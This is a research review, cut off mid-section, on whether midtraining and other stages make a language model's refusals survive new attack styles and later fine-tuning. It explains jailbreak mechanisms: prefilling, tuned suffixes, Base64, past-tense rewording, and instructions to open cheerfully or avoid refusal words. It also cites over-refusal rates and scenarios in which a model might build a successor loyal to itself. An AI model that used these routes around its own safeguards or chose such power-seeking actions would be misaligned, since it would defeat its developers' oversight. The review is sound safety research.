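# Whether intermediate training stages change how far a language model's safety behaviour generalizes

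## Training stages and how safety generalization is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) after a stretch of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, from which it learns language and facts. They later teach it to follow instructions and to refuse requests for things like malware or poisons. Teaching it to refuse is called safety fine-tuning, which takes up a small part of training and covers a limited set of examples. Its effect often fails when a harmful request takes a form the examples did not include, or after someone trains the model further for an unrelated purpose. Several research groups have therefore moved safety material earlier in training, or added some other preparatory stage there. Whether this helps depends on what counts as a "stage" and on which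 kind of failure is being tested for.

### The stages in order

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining continued next-token prediction on 50 billion tokens of different data: 25 billion from long web documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality mixture, and 1 billion from multiple-choice questions, included so that the models would know the format of the later tests. It also increased the length of text the models could take in at once from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

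The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example conversations. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes. About 150,000 of the conversations, roughly 7%, were safety examples. So safety fine-tuning is usually part of this stage and the next rather than a separate stage.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 pairs, 26,000 of them about safety, and ended training after this stage. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers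 more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully documented pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, a further stage on long documents, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

### Two loss functions

A loss function is the quantity that training pushes down. In pretraining and midtraining it runs over every token $x_1, \dots, x_T$ of a text:

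$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $x_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. The loss is large wherever the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Supervised fine-tuning normally keeps the same formula but sums only over the set $R$ of positions that belong to the assistant's response:

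$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{resp}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in R} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of loss, which differ by a few lines of code. Every token is a target in midtraining, while in SFT the code replaces the targets for the system and user text with a value that the loss ignores. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later training stages of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, describes the same change from midtraining to SFT, followed by separate objectives for DPO and reinforcement learning.

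A training example might show a user asking how to break into a neighbour's email and the assistant declining. Under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}$, training corrects the model on every word of both the request and the refusal, so the model can learn how people phrase such requests, what tends to surround them, and that a refusal follows. Under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{resp}}$, training corrects the model only on the words of the refusal. The model still reads the request, and the corrections still reach the parts of the network that process it, but they reward only what helps predict the refusal. If one word in the request is enough to predict the refusal, the loss doesn't reward learning anything more about the request.

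*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats the response-only loss as one case of a weighted loss, with weight 0 on prompt tokens and 1 on response tokens. It warns that a model trained this way may struggle with novel prompts and may overfit to common response patterns. This warning is about instruction following in general. It plausibly applies to refusals too, but that needs separate evidence.

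Alignment documents are pretraining-style texts about how AI systems behave or should behave, such as an article explaining why an AI system ought to decline certain requests. They have no user and no response, so the response-only loss hardly applies to them, and they fit naturally into a stage that trains on every token.

### Is midtraining a separate stage?

The term "mid-training" is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Training in several stages like this is an older practice, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, states.

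Two surveys from October 2025 argue that midtraining is a distinct stage of training. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, argue that better data, a changed schedule for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and longer context reinforce one another and so form a coherent phase. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, agree that the stage is distinct but call the concept "theoretically nebulous". One developer uses the word for adding languages and long documents, another for a controlled shift in the data, and a third for lowering the learning rate on a selected mixture. Tu and colleagues still distinguish midtraining from continued pretraining (further training on the text of one domain). They say midtraining keeps a share of the original data and inherits the learning-rate dynamics of pretraining.

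*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) treats the difference between midtraining and continued pretraining as a matter of degree, with continued pretraining as the limiting case in which the share of general text reaches zero. In its experiments with small models, those that kept some general text in their training data performed better on the target domain and forgot less than those switched entirely to code or mathematics.

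What is called midtraining varies widely in practice, which favours the sceptics. Mo and colleagues list one model with 20 billion tokens of midtraining and another with a trillion. Zhao and colleagues use the name for training finished base models on about 200 million tokens. Tice and colleagues used about 250 times as many tokens for midtraining and 20 times as many for instruction tuning. Learning-rate schedules also differ. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a learning rate that falls from its pretraining plateau to nearly zero, whereas Tice and colleagues "refreshed" theirs, starting a new schedule for midtraining.

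The boundary between midtraining and SFT is no firmer. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining. Models trained on an intermediate version of their mixture scored 50.7 on average with this material and 48.8 without it. They saved the special tokens that mark where a speaker's turn begins and ends for SFT. When they tried including these tokens in midtraining, the model began to emit them in its answers, the scoring program could no longer parse the output, and accuracy on the arithmetic test GSM8K fell from 49.43 to 0. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, wrapped their midtraining reasoning records in the chat template, the fixed markers that separate system, user and assistant text.

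So we can infer little from the name about how a model was trained. The useful part of the definition is that the stage comes after pretraining and before instruction tuning, and trains on selected data with next-token loss over all tokens. Reports of any particular result need to state the quantity of text, its format and the learning rate separately.

### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual score for safety is the attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as having drawn out the undesirable behaviour. For $n$ harmful requests $P_1, \dots, P_n$, a disguise $\tau$ applied to each, a model $L$ and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the simplest version is

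$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i)),\, P_i\big)$$

A lower attack success rate is safer, but each term in the formula involves a choice that can affect the result. The judge is usually another language model, and a different judge gives a different rate. The number of tries also matters. If each attempt at a request has a one in ten chance of success, an attacker with ten independent attempts succeeds about 65% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two rates can be compared only when they estimate comparable quantities and both estimates are valid. Comparisons between rates from different papers often meet neither condition.

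A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so ASR should be reported alongside a measure of over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures both the over-refusal rate, which is how often a model refuses harmless prompts, and the harmful compliance rate, which is how often it produces unsafe content in response to toxic ones. Across 21 openly available models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated ($r = -0.032$), so neither can substitute for the other. Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.70% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures.

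Older over-refusal tests also no longer distinguish between current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found refusal rates of 0.4 to 2.8% on XSTest, a widely used suite, and 15.2 to 45.2% on the newer FalseReject. In the same study, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5 from one hard suite of harmless prompts, and the model itself declined only a further 6.2%. An experiment on training stages therefore has to count the model's own refusals separately from filter blocks.

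### Three outcomes under one word

Researchers say that safety "generalizes" when they mean quite different things.

Resistance to unseen attack styles means that a model still refuses harmful requests when they are worded in ways its safety data did not cover. For instance, the safety data might contain plain requests and role-play, while the test uses ciphers or nonsense suffixes that an algorithm has tuned to break that particular model. The type of harm requested may already appear in the safety data.

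To test whether safety behaviour survives later training, researchers measure the attack success rate (ASR), train the model on harmless data, and measure ASR again with the same prompts. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses one pass over GSM8K arithmetic problems as the harmless training. Zhao and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general conversations and, in another test, reinforcement learning with neither safety prompts nor safety rewards. Studies need to report both the change in ASR and its final level, since a model whose ASR goes from 40% to 41% has preserved its behaviour very well but is still unsafe.

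Safety behaviour can also be tested in unfamiliar situations that involve no harmful request. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios in which the model must pick one of two actions, such as building a successor system loyal to its developers' specification or one loyal to itself. The score is the share of misaligned choices, not an ASR. The safety examples in their instruction tuning mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power, so success on one gives little reason to expect success on the other. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing well in a written scenario differs from acting well on a long task with real tools.

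An average can easily blur these distinctions. Suppose developers train two models to refuse harmful requests, using examples made directly and through role-play. Model A gets ordinary safety fine-tuning, and Model B gets the same fine-tuning after an extra intermediate stage. Testers then send each model 100 harmful requests in each of four styles.

| Attack style | In the safety data? | ASR before safety training | ASR, model A | ASR, model B |
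|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | yes | 60% | 4% | 5% |
| Role-play | yes | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| Cipher | no | 50% | 46% | 22% |
| Rare language | no | 60% | 58% | 28% |
| All four | | 60% | 29% | 16% |

Model A's overall rate halved almost entirely because its rate on the familiar styles fell from 65% to 6%. Its rate on the new styles went from 55% to 52%, a change too small to distinguish from chance with 200 prompts. Model B is slightly worse than Model A on the familiar styles and far better on the new ones. If nine-tenths of the test suite had been familiar attacks, the overall scores would have been 10.6% for Model A and 8.8% for Model B, which would have mostly hidden the difference on the new styles.

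Model B's advantage could still mean little. If it also refuses 30% of harmless cipher puzzles where model A refuses 3%, it may have learned to treat ciphers themselves as a reason to refuse. If a round of arithmetic training sends its rate on new styles back to 50%, its resistance did not survive further training. The table also doesn't measure what either model would do as an autonomous agent that discovers a way to avoid being shut down.

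### Isolating the stage

An experiment with three identical models would settle whether the position of safety texts in training matters. One model would train on a fixed set of safety texts during midtraining, the second would train on the same texts at another point, and the third would train on an equal quantity of ordinary text. All three would then go through the same later training and be tested with the same prompts and the same judge. The third model is needed because an extra stage of any content might change how a model responds to later training. Liu and colleagues include such a control, a baseline that continues on web text for the same number of tokens, but they measure prediction loss rather than safety.

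Safety experiments come close to this design, but they change the amount of safety text along with its timing. Sam and colleagues keep the data sources and the later training fixed and introduce the safety material at the start of a 600-billion-token run, or after 20% or 60% of it. The material is therefore present for two and a half times as many tokens in the earliest condition as in the latest. They reply that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with quantity. That result shows that more safety text is not always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best regardless of timing. In the experiments of Tice and colleagues, models given the synthetic documents throughout training received about ten times as many of those tokens as models given them only in midtraining.

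Equalizing the token count creates a new difference, because the same number of tokens makes up a larger share of the training data when added over a shorter period. Liu and colleagues found that a high share was tolerable when the data was introduced early, but that a lower share was needed when it was introduced late.

Zhao and colleagues train a model on the same reasoning records during either midtraining or SFT. Midtraining computes the loss on every token and makes one pass over the data, while SFT computes it only on response tokens and makes three passes. The two stages also pack examples together differently. Since SFT repeats the data more, repetition would not explain a better result from midtraining. The difference in loss could explain it, though, in which case the stage's position in training would have little to do with the result.

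Learning rate is a less obvious factor. A document changes the parameters less when the model trains on it near the end of a decaying schedule. The schedule also affects later training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that omitting the decay improves supervised fine-tuning. A midtraining stage that restarts the learning rate could therefore alter the effect of safety fine-tuning, regardless of what its documents are about.

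Overlap between training data and test data inflates scores, and ordinary checks catch only some of it. Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets of some benchmarks inside popular training collections. Removing the copies lowered some scores considerably and left others unchanged. Filters that look for shared strings of words miss paraphrases, as Tu and colleagues note. This is a serious gap for safety tests, since a newly worded prompt can use a trick that appears many times in the training data. Zhao and colleagues exclude from their main averages two safety benchmarks that share a source with their training data. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents around each of 2,671 scenarios and none for the other 1,503. Those 1,503 serve as a held-out set, but they come from the same question writer and have the same two-option form as the rest.

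Most of these experiments train each model only once. A single run of Tice and colleagues' pipeline takes about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, and their error bars reflect eight ways of wording the questions, not repeated training. The five "seeds" behind Sam and colleagues' attack rates appear to be five samples of answers from the same model. Liu and colleagues average over five seeds, but these vary only the fine-tuning step. Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how much results can vary between training runs. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice on their 32-billion-parameter model, changing only the random seed. The gains they report from merging the two resulting models imply that the runs differed by about 1.3 points on mathematics and about 3 on a variant of GSM8K. A gap of that size between two safety recipes, each trained once, could be due to chance.

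## Why safety fine-tuning can stay shallow

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with a few stock phrases. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. A Gemma chat model from Google opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour close to that of the pretrained model. They call this shallow safety alignment.

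The simplest test used base models, which had no safety training. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For base Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught these models to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training can therefore reach a low attack success rate (ASR) by teaching only the opening of a refusal.

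### Measuring depth token by token

To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared an aligned model (one after safety training) with its base model at every position of a harmful answer. Both models read the same harmful request $x$ and the same first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer $y$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart their probabilities for the next token $v$ are:

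$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

It is zero where the models agree, and large where the aligned model favours tokens that the base model thought unlikely.

Suppose each next token either refuses or complies. At the first position, the base model assigns a 20% probability to refusing and the aligned model assigns 95%. The KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is $0.95 \ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 \ln(0.05/0.80) \approx 1.34$. At the twentieth position, after nineteen tokens of harmful instructions, the base model assigns 1% to refusing and the aligned model 2%. The divergence there is $0.02 \ln 2 + 0.98 \ln(0.98/0.99) \approx 0.004$, over three hundred times smaller.

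Qi and colleagues found this general shape in both Llama and Gemma. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found it in the newer Llama 3.1 8B too, though the drop was gentler than in the invented example, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later in the first twenty tokens.

A low divergence at each late token is weaker evidence than it looks, because small chances add up. A model with a 2% chance of breaking off a harmful answer at each token has about a 55% chance of doing so within 40 tokens. So it also matters how the model responds to prefilling, where someone starts the harmful answer for it. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 42.1% with 5 harmful tokens prefilled, 51.5% with 10, and 57.0% with 40. Most of the rise in ASR came within the first 10 tokens, which fits the shallow account. Some resistance remained, since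 over 40% of the answers stayed below the judge's top score for harmfulness.

### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of a complete harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the chance of a compliant first token multiplied by the chance that the model carries on from it. Training can push this product towards zero by shrinking only the first factor, leaving the second at 1. An attacker can then get a harmful answer by writing the compliant opening for the model. Attackers can also get the model to produce the opening itself, either by adding a nonsense suffix tuned to make it begin with "Sure, here is" or by sampling many answers at unusual settings until one starts compliantly.

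Qi and colleagues think safety training leaves the second factor largely unchanged because it rarely covers responses that begin with harmful content. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a bomb recipe. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason why the later words of a refusal teach the model so little. During training, the gradient on a token's own logit equals one minus the probability the model already assigned to that token. If "I cannot" starts at 5%, the gradient is 0.95, but if the base model would continue the refusal as written with 95% confidence, it is only 0.05. The paper's theorem assumes that this confidence approaches 100%. In its measurements on two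 Llama models, confidence levelled off at around 50%, so later tokens still provide a fair amount of learning signal. But that signal trains the model to continue refusals and gives it no practice at abandoning a harmful answer. The lack of such examples in the data therefore seems a more important cause of the weakness to prefilling than the smaller gradients on later tokens.

### Recovery examples

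If the cause is situations missing from the training data, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues wrote recovery examples using 256 harmful requests. Each example contained a request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal that interrupts the answer mid-sentence. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. For every safety example, they mixed in four harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers to keep the model helpful.

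After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat differed more from its base model at late token positions. Its attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with 5 prefilled tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The rate also fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for tuned suffixes on HEx-PHI, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for unusual sampling settings. A general measure of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The prefilling test closely resembles the training, even though another model wrote its harmful openings. The suffix attack resembles the training less, and its success rate only halved. The comparison model also received no extra training, so some of the gain may come from training on 256 more refusals, regardless of what text preceded them.

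### What harmless fine-tuning does

Qi and colleagues also trace the damage that harmless fine-tuning does to refusals to the opening tokens. Instruction tuning had made Llama-2-7B-Chat assign very high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when responding to harmless requests. Datasets for summarizing chats (SAMSum) or writing database queries give the answer without such an opening. The model therefore assigns low probability to the first tokens of these answers, which produces large updates that plausibly disturb the refusal openings as well. Ten training steps on SAMSum raised the model's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.1%, and a full run of more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%.

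Their second remedy limits how far the opening tokens can move. It replaces the usual loss with

$$\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t}\right), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta_t$ sets the strictness at position $t$. Compared with ordinary training, each token's update gets a weight of $2/(1 + e^{-\beta_t \Delta_t})$. The weight is 1 at the start. Once training has raised a token's probability from 10% to 40%, it is 0.12 if $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.93 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 from there on, so the opening soon stops moving while the rest of the answer trains almost normally. Because the weight starts at 1, the first few steps have no protection. They therefore added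 a learning-rate warmup, in which the step size rises gradually over the first ten steps.

The table gives ASR after further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 1.5%. The last column starts from the model trained on recovery examples.

| Later training data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warmup | Constrained loss, no warmup | Constrained loss, warmup | Recovery-trained, ordinary loss |
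|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K arithmetic | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The constrained loss clearly matters when the fine-tuning data is harmful, since warmup alone did nothing there. On SAMSum, a harmless dataset, ten steps of warmup with the ordinary loss prevented nearly all of the erosion in safety without making the summaries worse, while the constrained loss without warmup prevented almost none. Much of the apparent fragility of safety training was damage from a few oversized first steps. This is consistent with the idea that the early updates do the harm, but it is poor evidence that harmless fine-tuning requires special protection of the opening tokens. It also means that two studies of how safety survives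 later training can disagree simply because one used warmup. Fine-tuning on the arithmetic data in GSM8K barely reduced safety, so GSM8K is a mild test of whether safety survives, at least for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Results are worse in other models and settings. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on only 100 harmless examples. Even with the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the attack success rate exceeded 52%. Random examples did more damage, so gradient conflict affects how much safety is lost, but refusals can collapse even when there is little conflict. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes most of the drift to examples with large gradients, where the model's predictions are far from the training answers.

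Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't have to weaken a model's safety behaviour. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks. Afterward, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 6.28% of test requests on average. The figure was 0.58% when a tenth of the training data consisted of safety examples that the model had generated itself, with its unsafe answers corrected. Replacing those examples with BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised it to 31.60%, so adding safety data doesn't guarantee a safer model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers preserved guardrails. Whether safety behaviour survives training on general data alone is discussed again with the midtraining experiments.

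### Does pretraining pull models back?

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other proposed causes, including a "safe basin" of parameter values that further training can leave, and the dominance of pretraining data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the second idea elasticity and compare datasets to springs joined end to end. The larger dataset is the stiffer spring, so a disturbance mostly stretches the smaller one, and further training pulls the model back towards its pretraining behaviour. If this were right, safety behaviour would last longer when taught during pretraining.

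A theorem about three datasets supports this: a large one for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment, and a still smaller one that acts as a disturbance. Let $k$ be the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. With a trillion pretraining tokens and 100 million alignment tokens, $k$ would be 10,000. According to the theorem, the disturbance changes the model's fit to the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

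The argument fails. The theorem describes a single model fitted to all three sets pooled together, whereas real training uses them in sequence. During fine-tuning on chat summaries, the loss is computed only on those summaries, and the trillion earlier tokens affect the result only through the parameters they produced. A model fitted to the pool would hardly be aligned even before fine-tuning, because alignment data would make up only one part in ten thousand. A ratio of $k$ can also coexist with a tiny effect, since in the proof the change in fit to the alignment data shrinks in proportion to $1/k$.

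There is also a mistake in the signs. The proof gives each dataset a random weight, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, independent and with the same distribution and a mean of 1. For a very small disturbance, the rate of change for the pretraining data works out as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_1 x_3}{k x_1 + x_2}\right] - \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The proof drops $x_2$ from the denominator, which turns the first term into $1/k$ and makes the difference positive. But the dropped part is as large as the difference itself. With $x_2$ kept, the expression is negative for every $k$ above 1, and the matching expression for the alignment data is exactly $-k$ times that, so it is positive. Ji and colleagues describe a lower value of their measure as a better fit, but their formula subtracts the code length from a constant, so a higher value is better. The mathematics therefore implies that the disturbance slightly harms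 the fit to pretraining data and slightly improves the fit to alignment data, which is the opposite of elasticity.

Each experiment has to be judged on its own. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on answers from later ones, and later snapshots on answers from earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the two directions use different target answers, and the earlier snapshots' answers may simply be easier to predict.

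Another experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training lost their safety faster. Safety also declined faster in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining, which is the best evidence that pretraining matters. Still, larger and longer-trained models may pick up any new behaviour from fewer examples, and results from unsafe data don't show what training on harmless data would do.

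*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains the rebound partly by how varied a model's aligned answers are, without reference to the size of the pretraining set. In the simplest case, the force pushing an aligned model away from its current behaviour is roughly the share of aligned answers times the sum of the squared probabilities within those answers. That sum is near 1 for a model with one stock refusal and small for a model with many different ones. At 95% aligned answers, sums of 0.8 and 0.1 give forces of 0.76 and about 0.1. Uniform refusals would therefore be much easier to reverse, wherever in training the model learned them. The paper also found that models which had lost their alignment relearned it faster than they had first learned it. A model that had simply returned to its pretraining state would have relearned it at the original pace.

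Models sometimes rebound, but the evidence doesn't show that the size of pretraining causes this. The elasticity argument therefore gives only weak support for moving safety training earlier.

### Similarity between safety data and later data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose instead that guardrails fail when the later fine-tuning data resembles the safety data. A model that learned to refuse from a narrow range of examples would lose those refusals when later trained on similar examples. They trained base Llama-2 models on 52,000 general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 refusals. They chose refusals that were most similar to the later task, least similar to it, or random, measuring similarity with the model's internal representations of the text.

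With 5,000 refusals, the 7-billion-parameter models initially gave harmful answers to about 7% of requests. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised this to 44.67% for the models given similar refusals and 39.67% for those given dissimilar ones. After training on SAMSum, the rates were 39.00% and 35.67% respectively. Similarity accounted for only a few percentage points of an increase of roughly 30 or more. Using all of the roughly 7,700 refusals worked better than selecting either kind, with rates of 32.33% after Alpaca and 29.67% after SAMSum. When the later data was openly harmful, the dissimilar refusals did slightly worse than the similar ones (69.67% against 67.00%).

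Hsiung and colleagues emphasize a 10.33-point gap for the 13-billion-parameter models after training on SAMSum. Part of this gap existed before any later training, when models given similar refusals averaged 16.67% harmful answers, compared with 10.33% for models given dissimilar ones.

One result suggests that the format of the later data matters a great deal. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples, all asking for lists, raised the figure for the 7-billion-parameter models from about 7% to over 70%. A developer who can't predict how others will fine-tune a model might add more varied refusals, which they could do at any stage.

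### Deepening refusals late in training

Since 2025, several groups have tried to make safety training less shallow without changing pretraining. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) arranges preference optimization in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, the staged method scored 9.0 and standard direct preference optimization scored 3.3. Bach and colleagues instead penalize tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 23.0% to 0.5%. Training on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues cut it to 0.8% in the same test.

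Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have more text in which to go wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes RECAP, which starts some of the model's reasoning with unsafe text from another model and rewards the model for recovering. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains recovery from the model's own unsafe reasoning. In tests that began with the shortest unsafe passage, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Qwen model scored 74.8 for safety with Self-ReSET, 38.9 with RECAP and 13.7 with neither. When the tests began with a complete unsafe train of thought, the Self-ReSET model's score fell to 39.7, while Qwen3-8B's fell only from 87.7 to 81.1. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) puts harmful passages at random places inside safe answers and trains the model to back up and correct them.

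Training can also move the decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before replying. The divergence from the untrained model then spreads over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. The early tokens still carry the safety training, but they now contain a judgement that an attacker must get past instead of a stock phrase. Overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so someone who can write part of the model's output still has some influence over its safety.

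*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests why late training can achieve this much. The study inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the model's internal state at those points. That state separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as the answer went on, even though the model kept writing. The models could already detect the harm but lacked a way for that detection to change what they wrote.

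Much of the work on earlier stages starts from the worry that safety added only in post-training stays shallow. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives this as a reason to intervene in pretraining. Ordinary safety fine-tuning is often shallow, which is a good reason to try intervening earlier. But it doesn't show that an earlier stage is necessary, because 256 recovery examples at the very end of training changed the model's behaviour deep into an answer. The case for starting early is stronger where late remedies fell short. After recovery training, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 55.2%, and tuned suffixes still worked on nearly one request in five. An earlier intervention would need to improve on figures like these when compared with a model that received the same amount of extra safety data late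 in training.

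## Format and objective mismatch, and warmup stages meant to reduce it

Deeper refusals help a model recover once it has started a harmful answer, but that doesn't explain why the model started answering a request it would have refused in plainer words. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes, and papers on the subject still start from them.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

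One cause is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, researchers instructed GPT-4 to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Instruction tuning rewards following such a harmless-looking instruction, and in pretraining text a refusal rarely follows such a phrase. Replacing the phrase with "Hello!" stopped the harmful answers, so the wording of the phrase mattered. In another test, the researchers prohibited the usual vocabulary of refusals. When they inverted those rules, GPT-4 gave no harmful answer to any prompt in the set.

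The other cause is mismatched generalization, where safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than capability training. GPT-4 could follow requests written in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits, probably because pretraining had included plenty of it. Safety training probably included none, so the model had never learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 prompts from the developers' safety testing. They then tried the strongest attacks on 317 more prompts that GPT-4 had written. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the safety testing. An on-topic answer counted as a success even if it was inaccurate.

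The two causes call for different remedies. More varied safety text, at any stage, could plausibly narrow a gap in coverage. It's much less clear how it would resolve a conflict between obeying and refusing, which depends on how much weight training gives each. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't resolve the conflict either, and may widen the coverage gap, because larger models learn more formats that safety training doesn't cover.

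In practice the two causes are hard to separate. The Base64 attack worked best when the prompt also asked for the answer in Base64, so, like the cheerful opening, it partly exploits how refusals depend on an answer's first words. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two-cause explanation a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for many failures are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that attack techniques a model resists individually may work when combined, because the combination is further from the training examples.

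### A change of tense

Changing the tense of a harmful request, a more ordinary change than encoding it in Base64, could also be enough to get past refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if any of them produced a harmful answer. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with GPT-4 as the judge.

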